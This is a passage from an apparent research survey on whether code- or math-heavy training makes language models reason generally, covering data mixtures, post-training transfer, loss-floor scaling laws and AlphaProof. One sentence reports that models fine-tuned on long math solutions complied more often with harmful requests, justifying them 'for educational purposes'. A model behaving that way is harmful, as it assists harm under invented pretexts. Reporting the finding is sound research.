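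The most recent comparison, *The Magic Correlations* (2026) by Fan, Paparas and colleagues, had mixed results. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures containing 25%, 35% or 45% code, then calculated the correlation between the share of code and test scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rose in step with the share of code, and −1 that they fell in step with it. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the correlation was −0.77 on PIQA, which asks about everyday objects and actions, and about as strongly negative on HellaSwag. It was +0.51 on SIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations. Fan and colleagues suggest that code lacks descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract reasoning.

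The design can't isolate the effect of code. Whenever the share of code rose by 10 percentage points, the share of curated text such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and books also rose by 10, and web text fell by 20. Scores would therefore correlate equally with code and with curated text. HellaSwag scores may have fallen because the models were trained on less web text, and SIQA scores may have risen because they were trained on more books. With only nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.51 could also easily be chance, since it would have to exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual test of significance. The negative results are more credible, partly because Zhao and colleagues also found small losses on PIQA and HellaSwag.

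These papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they did different things with different kinds of data.

| Paper | What counted as code | How it entered the training data | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Programs and markup, including Markdown and HTML | As a share of the mixture, up to 100% | Best overall at about 25% |
| Ma and colleagues | A public collection of Python files | Added to a fixed amount of text | Small gains in reasoning |
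| Fan and colleagues | Programs and software documentation | 25% to 45%, rising together with curated text | Losses on physical common sense, mixed elsewhere |
| Zhao and colleagues | Standalone programs without comments | In place of all other kinds of data | Lower average in mathematics |

Training on code tends to look more beneficial when "code" is defined more broadly. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that English explanations, rather than the programs, produced many of the gains. Definitions can't explain all the differences between papers, though, because the amount of other data also varied.

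Post-training experiments should be considered separately from experiments that train on code from scratch, because the two give different results about which features of code matter. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing general models on altered versions of code. Damaging the code's structure, such as by removing all the spaces, hurt performance more than changing names, keywords or comments. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code. In the networks that Uchiyama and colleagues trained from scratch, by contrast, removing the comments and scrambling the names was enough to reduce the FLD score to zero. The results probably differ because Waheed and colleagues' models had already learned English in pretraining and did not need to learn it from the code.

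## What math-heavy training shows, and why most of it starts from a general model

Mathematics has been proposed more explicitly than code as a route to general reasoning. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2019) predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, and argued that the best way to achieve this was to first build a system with superhuman mathematical ability. Szegedy, then at Google, published a later version as a conference paper in 2020.

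### The argument for mathematics

Szegedy defines mathematics broadly, as anything that someone can specify precisely, for example as a computer program. Under this definition, checking a chip design or working out what a physical model predicts is mathematical reasoning, as long as the premises are completely formal. He adds that mathematics has many loosely connected fields with their own styles of proof, and that people spend years becoming experts in a few of them. He concludes that a system that could learn to reason in virtually any of these fields could probably learn to handle any science, once someone had formalized it precisely.

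The point about variety matters most here because it suggests that mathematics might be a single domain broad enough to satisfy the coverage view. But Szegedy wasn't sure that skill would spread even within mathematics. He says his plan could fail if the system formalizes much of one field but never manages to formalize the next because the two are too different. His conclusion is also weaker than a claim that training on mathematics alone would produce skill in other domains, because it is about what the system could learn later from a newly formalized science.

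Pure mathematics contains no information about the physical or social world. A mathematician can work out orbits under an inverse-square or inverse-cube law of gravity, but no proof can settle which law the planets obey. Szegedy concedes this by requiring that someone formalize the science first. This doesn't rule out general reasoning from training on mathematics alone, since general reasoning doesn't include knowledge of facts, and a prompt could state the law.

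A harder problem is that, outside mathematics, finding the right premises often takes most of the effort. A manager trying to explain why a good employee resigned has to decide which of many details matter and whom to believe, and after that the deduction may take one step. Theorems come with their premises stated, so a model trained on them would get a lot of practice at deduction but very little at this kind of judgement.

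Szegedy's plan does include some practice at interpreting what people write. People have formalized only a tiny part of mathematics, and the Kepler conjecture alone took over 20 person-years. He therefore wants the system to learn autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical writing into statements that a proof checker can verify. Papers leave assumptions unstated and use notation inconsistently, so the system has to work out what the author meant. Szegedy expects better reasoning to help it fill larger gaps in informal arguments, and better translation to give it more formal data for learning to reason.

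This plan needs English prose about mathematics, which is far from a strict corpus. Early success at the translation step also came from large language models rather than from a system trained on mathematics alone. Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues (2022) found in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that such models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle/HOL, a formal proof language.

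### What the math models learned first

The best-known language models for mathematics all began as something else.

| Model | Starting point | Training before mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minerva (Google, 2022) | PaLM | Web pages, books, conversations, news and code |
| Llemma (EleutherAI and others, 2023) | Code Llama | General text, then mostly code |
| DeepSeekMath (DeepSeek, 2024) | DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 | Code and general text |
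| DeepSeekMath-V2 (DeepSeek, 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base | A broad general mixture |

Most math-heavy training starts from a general model partly because the supply of mathematical text is limited. MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max contains just over 70 billion tokens of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would support a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, while the largest version of Minerva has 540 billion. Another reason is that a math model has to handle questions in ordinary language, which its starting model can already do.

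None of these models can show what mathematics alone teaches, and no well-known large model seems able to. Some formal-proof systems have trained on little besides mathematics, but they produce only proof steps, so nobody can test them on anything else. Zhao and colleagues' experiment removing mathematics from a large mixture has the same limits as their experiment with code.

### Math-only post-training

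Most of the evidence therefore comes from general models that received further training on mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models with strong math scores. They used four math tests, four tests of other reasoning (programming, graduate-level science, planning and medical exams) and four tests that they class as non-reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Their transferability index compares each model with the model it started from:

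index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means a model improved half as much elsewhere as it did in mathematics. A negative index means it got worse elsewhere.

Huan and colleagues conclude that most models failed to transfer their gains, but their detailed figures are more mixed. Eight of the nine models trained by imitation improved on other reasoning tests, seven of them with an index between 13 and 34, but all nine got worse on the non-reasoning tests. All six models trained by reinforcement learning improved on other reasoning tests, and five of them also improved on the non-reasoning tests.

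These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled trial on Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model without post-training. They trained two copies on 47,000 math problems. One learned to imitate solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with wrong answers filtered out. The other made 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for correct answers. The table gives average scores in percent.

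| Tests | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but their four scores average 51.0.)

The row that excludes ACPBench, the planning test, is more informative. The untrained model scored 10.7% on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions, well below what guessing would normally give, probably because it failed to answer in the required form. Both kinds of training raised the score above 65%. With ACPBench excluded, imitation barely improved other reasoning, while reinforcement learning still improved it by nearly 10 points.

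ACPBench also distorts the index. Huan and colleagues trained a second imitation model on solutions without long reasoning, and its index for other reasoning was 741.5, even though it got worse at programming and medical questions. Without ACPBench, that index would be about −25, and the index of the model trained by reinforcement learning would fall from 79.6 to about 15.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu et al., 2026) also applied reinforcement learning to one domain at a time. The gains generalized inconsistently and could vanish in domains that required different patterns of reasoning.

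### Training on a model's own outputs

Huan and colleagues first credited reinforcement learning for the transfer they found. Their paper's version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, instead credits on-policy training, which uses outputs the model itself produced. On this account, the training signal can be either a reward or ordinary supervised learning. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a modified form of imitation that outperformed the standard one in mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

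This explanation fits the measurements in the first version. A solution from another model contains many tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so imitating it changes many probabilities, including some unrelated to mathematics. A model's own successful attempt consists of things it was already fairly likely to write. Huan and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions had moved from the original's, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. On a test of following instructions, the divergence was 0.283 after one kind of imitation and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. When asked to write a resignation email, a model trained by imitation used 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively",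 which belong in a math solution.

If this is right, on-policy training transfers well partly because it changes so little. A small adjustment to existing behaviour preserves what the model could already do and may make useful habits more frequent, but it is unlikely to teach the model many new skills.

### When imitation transfers

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to imitate worked solutions can also improve its performance outside mathematics. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 math problems with verified solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the results resembled those of Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. Over eight passes, several scores outside mathematics fell and then rose above their starting level. The scores dipped while the model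 was writing very long answers in which it kept trying unproductive approaches, and they recovered as the answers became shorter.

Repetition itself seems to help. With the number of updates and the batch size held fixed, eight passes through about 2,560 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass through all 20,480. But scores fell broadly when training ran for 16 passes at a high learning rate that never decreased.

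The content of the solutions also mattered. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's scores, in percent, after training on different data. AIME24 is a high-school competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Training data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
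| The same solutions, long reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short solutions written by people | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 7 + 5 to make 26. It contains almost no mathematical knowledge and no science, yet training on it raised the science score by nine points and nearly tripled the score on AIME24. In the solutions, a model tries a combination, detects that it fails, and goes back. Ren and colleagues suggest that this procedure is what transfers.

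That is striking evidence for spillover from a very narrow dataset, but the effect depends heavily on the model being trained. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with weaker reasoning, gained less than one point on MATH500, another math test, after training on Countdown. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the math solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly. The 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to write long answers, but its scores rose little or fell, even in mathematics.

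After training on the long math solutions, models also complied more often with harmful requests. Rationalisations such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67.3% of the responses to these requests, up from 6.3% before training.

Ren and colleagues' results weaken the claim that transfer requires training on a model's own outputs, since all the training solutions came from other models. With an equal number of updates, imitating these solutions even worked better than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, though the two runs used different amounts of computing power. Training on a model's own outputs may still be the safer way to avoid damaging its other abilities.

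### Self-made coding tasks that raise math scores

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a language model without any outside problems. The model invents small programming tasks, a Python interpreter checks them, and the same model tries to solve them. In some tasks, the model gets a program and an input and must work out the output. In others, it must find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The model gets a higher reward for inventing tasks it rarely solves, but nothing for tasks it always or never solves.

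This training raised the average math score of a general model with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 points, and raised the score of a code-specialised model of the same size by 15.2. Models trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary coding problems gained only 0.65 points on average. Practice on code alone can therefore improve a model's math considerably, but both starting models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, whose pretraining included a great deal of mathematics. The coding tasks contained no algebra lessons, so they probably made the models better at using algebra they had already learned.

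### Drawing out an ability or creating one

Pretraining could explain nearly all these results. Qwen3 models had trained on 36 trillion tokens before Ren and colleagues trained them on math solutions totaling at most 336 million tokens, about a thousandth of a percent as many. If a model answers more science questions correctly after playing Countdown, it must have learned the science in pretraining, and it may have learned much of the reasoning there too. The game could have taught it only to take longer and check its work.

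In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that the starting model matters. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 math problems. On many tests outside mathematics, one model improved while the other declined. Gemma had already received general post-training and Qwen had not, so differences in pretraining may not be the only cause.

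Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 answers from Qwen before training and 16 after. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the earlier 16. On one programming question, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later answers used binary search.

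Those strategies could be new, but 16 samples can't establish that. If a model uses a strategy with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A strategy that the model uses once in a thousand answers has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 answers and a 64% chance in 1,024. Cheng and colleagues compared success over 1,024 attempts and found that training most often, especially in mathematics, raised the success rate for a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024. The model had become more reliable at what it could already do but had lost some rare solutions. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen rarely solved, the single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34.0% to 51.0%. Training could have produced even these gains by making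 very rare strategies more common.

A cleaner test has to control what the model learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using networks of 100 million parameters trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems. The same calculation could appear in different stories, such as ones about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers varied the share of pretraining data that used a second kind of story, then gave every network the same reinforcement learning, half of it on that second kind.

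When the second story made up none or 0.1% of pretraining, the networks failed to transfer their arithmetic to it, despite the later reinforcement learning. With 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples of that story had only two. The failure makes sense, because a network that never produces a correct answer never receives a reward to learn from. The networks may have lacked vocabulary rather than reasoning, since a network that was never trained on text about teachers has no useful representation of the word.

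Another of their experiments shows that post-training can extend an ability. Networks pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations almost never solved problems with 15 to 20, even in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, they began to solve them. The networks had learned every individual operation in pretraining, but the longer combinations were new. When the reinforcement learning problems were as easy as those in pretraining, the networks solved them more reliably but didn't solve a wider range of them. So drawing out an ability and creating one aren't completely separate, because post-training can build longer chains from steps a model already knows, though it still depends on earlier data for the steps.

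The failures of math-only post-training are indirect evidence too. A general model that gets worse at conversation after imitating math solutions has lost an ability it learned earlier, which a model trained only on mathematics would never have had. The forum post *Narrow finetuning is different* warns that narrow finetuning leaves most of a model's behaviour outside the training objective and may produce more fragile learning than ordinary training. A disappointing result could therefore come from how the mathematics was added.

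Separating the two explanations at a larger scale would require two models of the same size, trained from scratch on the same number of tokens, one on a broad mixture and the other on mathematical text alone. Researchers would then give both models identical post-training on mathematics and test them before and after it on puzzles that use only words common in the mathematical corpus, with many attempts per puzzle. If only the broadly trained model improved, the post-training was probably drawing out abilities that the broad data had supplied. If the mathematics-only model also improved, broad pretraining would not be necessary for that transfer. Both models would need to be large enough to benefit from the post-training, and there may be too little mathematical text to train a model of that size. Ren and colleagues found that even a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gained less from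 math solutions than the one with 14 billion.

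## Whether scale can lift the ceiling on transfer

In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller version of this comparison between broad and narrow training, without the post-training. They trained 528 language models from scratch, 88 on each of six datasets. StarCoder is code, ProofPile 2 is mostly mathematical text, and the other four (FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus) are mostly general text. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest of these runs used 4.84 × 10¹⁹ operations. To check their predictions, the researchers also trained one 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using 10²¹ operations. They measured each model's loss on other datasets as well as its own, so the ceiling on transfer can be quantified.

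### Predicting one loss from another

For a model trained on one dataset and tested on another, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this formula fits well:

L₁ ≈ K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

L₀ is the model's loss on the kind of data it trained on, and E₀ is the irreducible loss of that data. L₁ is the same model's loss on the second dataset. K and κ are fitted constants, and E₁|₀ is the transfer floor. When L₀ reaches E₀, the first term is zero and L₁ equals the floor.

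In an example with invented numbers, a model trains on code, whose irreducible loss is 0.8. K is 1.5, κ is 1.2, and the transfer floor on English is 3.0. A model trained on English could reach a loss as low as 2.0 on English.

| Loss on code | Loss on English |
| --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 4.50 |
| 1.3 | 3.65 |
| 0.9 | 3.09 |
| 0.8 (the minimum) | 3.00 |

The model becomes a perfect predictor of code, but its loss on English is still 1.0 higher than training on English would achieve. More parameters or more code can't reduce this gap, because in this formula they lower the loss on English only by lowering the loss on code.

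The researchers estimated a real floor by testing the 88 models trained on one dataset on a second, fitting a scaling law to the resulting losses, and taking its constant term. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had earlier described a simpler pattern, in which moving to a different kind of text adds a roughly constant amount to the loss, so K and κ are both 1. That pattern came from tests on books and Wikipedia, which are much closer to web text than code is.

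### Where the floors lie

The estimated floors were often well above the loss a model could reach by training directly on the second dataset. This was true even between SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, which are both broad mixtures. Broad data can therefore produce a floor too, so the coverage view depends on how high the floor is.

The table gives estimated floors for HellaSwag, the common-sense test. The correct answer in HellaSwag is the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday situation, and the loss covers only the words of that ending.

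| Training data | Floor on HellaSwag |
| --- | --- |
| FineWeb | 2.08 |
| SlimPajama | 2.08 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 2.10 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.12 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 2.39 |
| StarCoder (code) | 2.48 |

In the usual natural-logarithm units, a loss of 2.48 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 8%, and a loss of 2.08 means 12.5%. Training on code leaves a model worse at this task, but still far better than a model that knew nothing, which would guess among the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary and have a loss of about 10.4.

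A floor as low as 2.48 would be hard to explain if StarCoder contained no English. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that English inside code may be one reason losses on such different datasets predict each other. A corpus with no English would presumably have a much higher floor.

They also fitted a formula linking the HellaSwag losses of two models that have the same size and amount of data but different training sets. When the model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 3.12, the formula predicts a loss of 4.12 for the code-trained model, a gap of 1.00. When the first model's loss is 2.32, roughly what the fits predict for the 10²¹-operation run, the gap is 0.66. At the two models' loss floors, it is 0.36. On these estimates, scale can close nearly two thirds of the initial gap but no more.

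A frontier run would get most of the way to that limit. If the fits still held at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and there were enough fresh code, the code-trained model's HellaSwag loss would be about 2.54, compared with about 2.13 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu.

The clearest diminishing returns appeared in the opposite direction, from English to code. For models trained on datasets with little or no code, each further improvement in English lowered the loss on StarCoder by less. In the formula, returns diminish like this when κ is greater than 1. In the invented example, reducing the loss on code by the first 0.5 lowers the loss on English by 0.85, while reducing it by the last 0.1 lowers the loss on English by only 0.09.

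### How increasing returns can end at a floor

On many multiple-choice tests, the researchers instead found κ below 1, which means each further reduction in the training loss lowers the test loss by more than the one before. The test loss could still have a floor, even though this pattern seems to favor the scale view.

Code-trained models on HellaSwag are an example. Combining three of the published fits gives, approximately:

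HellaSwag loss ≈ 2.17·(L₀ − 0.85)^0.73 + 2.48

Here L₀ is the loss on code and 0.85 is its estimated minimum.

| Loss on code above its minimum | HellaSwag loss | Fall in HellaSwag loss per unit of code loss, since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 3.59 | |
| 0.20 | 3.15 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 2.88 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 2.72 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 2.48 | 4.9 |

As code loss falls, each further reduction of the same size lowers HellaSwag loss by more, but there is less code loss left to remove. Each time the remaining code loss halves, the remaining HellaSwag loss falls by only 40%. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026), which applies the same kind of formula to heart recordings, calls κ below 1 "diminishing returns" for this reason. The two papers describe the same curve, one in absolute terms and the other in proportion to the remaining loss.

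Increasing returns to a lower training loss also do not imply increasing returns to compute. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu and tested on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, κ is 0.36. By the fitted laws, ten times the compute removes about 39% of the excess training loss but only about 16% of the excess loss on ARC-Easy.

The estimated floor in that case is 0.07, so a large enough model would give the correct answers a probability of about 93% per token. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that tasks like ARC-Easy may lie in a rare part of the training data, which a model fits only when it is larger or trained for longer. This resembles the quantization model, in which a network learns the most useful skills first. If they are right, returns increase only if the training data covers the task at least occasionally. Web pages chosen for their educational value surely contain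 school science, but strict code contains very little of it for a larger model to learn from.

### What determines the curve

The formula has no separate term for model size, so a larger model should only move further along the same curve. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They compared transformers such as Llama with Mamba, a quite different kind of network, and varied the size, tokenizer, context length and optimizer settings. Most of these changes barely shifted the curve, but changing the pretraining data shifted it substantially.

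The table shows losses for models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. MMLU is an exam covering many academic subjects.

| Training data | HellaSwag, Llama / Mamba | MMLU, Llama / Mamba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.02 / 3.01 | 2.24 / 2.14 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted parts) | 3.26 / 3.23 | 4.46 / 4.51 |
| C4 | 2.95 / 2.94 | 5.33 / 5.04 |

C4, a collection of ordinary web text, is the best of the three for HellaSwag and the worst for MMLU. The choice of network matters little on either test.

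Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not see larger models do better on outside tests than smaller models with the same training loss. This favours the coverage view, because larger models would have done better if they gradually found general methods that smaller ones miss.

However, their models were all small and trained on general text or broad mixtures. They concede that much larger models could behave differently but consider it unlikely. They also cite work in which gradually adding layers during training changed how loss translated into accuracy, so the training procedure may matter too. A sudden switch to general methods at some much lower loss would not show up in these experiments.

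### From a floor in loss to a ceiling on ability

The fits predicted the results of runs with 20 times the compute of the largest run used in the fitting. A frontier run would have about ten million times the compute of that largest run. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that the irreducible losses are fundamentally difficult to estimate, and that errors in those estimates would be the likely reason if predictions failed at larger scales.

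A made-up example shows how easily a floor can be wrong. C is compute in operations:

- 2.48 + 0.50·(C/10²¹)^−0.16
- 2.30 + 0.68·(C/10²¹)^−0.134

These two curves never differ by more than about 1% between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, but their floors differ by 0.18, half the gap between the HellaSwag floors for StarCoder and FineWeb-Edu. Errors of about 1% are realistic. When the researchers predicted the larger models using only eight small runs on each new dataset, their best method was off by an average of 1.2% on HellaSwag and 10.2% on ARC-Easy.

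Two different formulas for the scaling law gave almost the same irreducible loss for code, 0.85 and 0.86, which is some evidence that the estimates are stable. But both formulas assume a power law, and both use the same small runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that well-tuned models with only a few million parameters follow scaling laws, but cautions against careless extrapolation. The 2026 studies seem to have applied these methods to new fields more than to larger models. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), for instance, studies particle physics and cites earlier work there in which the irreducible loss depended on how researchers represented the input. No one appears to have measured the irreducible loss of a code-only model near frontier scale.

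The definition also has a theoretical problem. A floor is the loss, on some other data, of the best possible predictor of the training data. If the training data is strict code, it contains no ordinary English paragraphs, so two models could predict code equally well but make completely different predictions about English. The loss on code can't determine which of them training will produce. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that very different networks trained on the same text behaved alike on other text, which eases this problem. It is unknown whether they would still agree on data that shares almost nothing with their training data.

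Even an exact floor would be a poor measure of reasoning, because most of the loss on English depends on vocabulary, grammar and facts. If 2% of the tokens in a text require reasoning, and a model unable to reason has an extra loss of 2 on each of them, its average loss rises by only 0.04. Unfamiliar idioms could easily add ten times as much to the loss of a model that reasons well. A model that reasons well could therefore have a higher floor on English than one that can't reason. Measuring the loss on answers to bit-string puzzles like those Breslow and colleagues gave Evo 2 would avoid much of this problem, but these floors are for English tests and general datasets.

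On the multiple-choice tests themselves, loss does indicate ability. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared each model's loss on the correct answers with its error rate and found roughly the same relationship for all six training sets. A code-trained model with a given HellaSwag loss gets about as many questions right as a web-trained model with the same loss, so a floor in the loss implies a limit on the score.

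However, the relationship has a long flat stretch where the loss improves but the score stays at chance. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, although its loss there followed the formula well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a linear scaling trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

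### When a lower loss doesn't help

In chemistry, a lower loss sometimes went with worse results. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in missing symbols in strings that represent molecules, such as CCO for ethanol. The models had up to 204 million parameters and trained on as many as 42.4 billion tokens, in four passes. The researchers then used them to predict 36 molecular properties, from toxicity to quantum-mechanical quantities.

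More parameters, more data and longer training all lowered the pretraining loss. They also lowered the loss on the molecules in the property tests, so a loss-to-loss curve would have shown steady improvement. Predictions of the properties improved less consistently. Larger models usually did better, but increasing the data from 2.7 to 5.3 billion tokens helped little or made results worse. Performance after fine-tuning soon levelled off with longer training. Sagawa and Kojima also froze the model and trained only a simple linear predictor on its internal activity, to test how accessible the relevant information was. On 26 of the 36 tasks, this predictor tended to get worse as the pretraining loss fell.

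So a model can learn more about which symbols follow which while becoming less useful for chemistry. This happened within a single domain, where transfer should be easiest. But the experiments on data and training length used a model with only 4.87 million parameters, which may have been too small to keep fitting the strings better without getting worse at something else. The benefit from larger models is at least consistent with the scale view.

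### What a little target data changes

The transfer floor describes a model that has never trained on the target data. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a formula that covers fine-tuning as well:

L = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the irreducible loss on the target. G is the transfer gap, the part of the excess loss that no amount of pretraining removes. Barnett takes the loss without fine-tuning to approach G + E as p grows, which is the transfer floor for a model of one fixed size. Fine-tuning multiplies the gap by f^−β, so enough target data would eliminate it.

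Barnett fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on small samples of five datasets, starting from different stages of its pretraining on a broad mixture of text. The last column follows from the fitted β.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Irreducible loss E | Increase in data that halves the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.54 | 280-fold |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 | 250-fold |
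| Enron emails | 0.60 | 1.37 | 80-fold |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 2.68 | 20-fold |
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 | 130,000-fold |

The transfer gap is smaller for the cat genome than for the statistics textbook, which is in English. Barnett explains that the genome is so unpredictable that there is little for any model to learn or miss. The Enron emails were in the pretraining data, yet they have a larger gap than mathematics papers that were not. The transfer gap is therefore an unreliable measure of how different two domains are. Barnett speculates that the gap shrinks as models grow, but tested only one model size.

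Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did vary the size. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python, and calculated how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to do equally well. They call this the effective data transferred:

D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. For English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, pretraining on English is equivalent to adding about 140 million characters of Python, though the figure in the paper's graph is closer to 300 million. Ten times the parameters multiplies this gain by 2.4, and ten times the Python multiplies it by 1.5.

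Hernandez and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of Python data, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while those pretrained on English kept improving. Pretraining on English helped with code, and larger models benefited more. If the same were true in reverse, a huge code model might need very little English text to learn the language well. They did not test that direction, however, and they stress that transfer between two domains can differ by direction. Their Python data also contained English comments and names, so a model trained only on it would already have seen some English.

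Their formula fits only when target data is scarce, and it stops working well before the limit of infinite N. In that limit, D_T would be infinite too, even for a single character of fine-tuning data. An unlimited English model would then predict Python as well as one trained on unlimited Python, so there would be no floor, contrary to the floor estimates. Despite the formula's limited range, Hernandez and colleagues used it to estimate, speculatively, that a text-trained model the size of GPT-3 starts out with the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply this by 2.8. That calculation treats examples in a prompt as if they were fine-tuning data. If it is even roughly right, a floor measured without examples understates what a model could do through in-context learning.

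Pretraining on another domain can also hurt performance. When plenty of Python was available, small models pretrained on English ended up worse than models trained on Python from the start, even after training on far more Python than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare it to starting a sport with bad habits. They leave open whether large models or better training settings would avoid it.

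## Whether narrow data limits performance inside the domain

A model trained on one domain might also fall short inside that domain if the best work there depends on skills that the domain's data doesn't teach. This doesn't always happen. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, with no human games or text in its training data.

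AlphaZero's network takes a position, gives probabilities for the next move, and estimates who will win. A search program uses both outputs to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search chose and the results of the games, which makes the next round of search stronger. The data covers a single game, but its supply is unlimited and it gets harder as the player improves.

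AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a blind test in 2020, the second version came close to the accuracy of laboratory methods for many proteins. It learned from shapes that experimenters had measured over about half a century and from the sequences of related proteins, because it had no set of rules to practise against. Its designers also built some knowledge of molecular geometry into the network, but they didn't need to train it on essays or source code.

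### A narrow prover that relied on a general model

Mathematics seems well suited to the same treatment, since Lean can check a proof as strictly as the rules of chess settle a game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. In place of a board position, AlphaProof has a list of what the proof has established and what it still has to show. In place of a move, it chooses a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof, and the search then concentrates on the part that looks hardest.

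The network has 3 billion parameters and was trained on narrow data. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, in roughly 50 passes. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs before it began to practise on its own.

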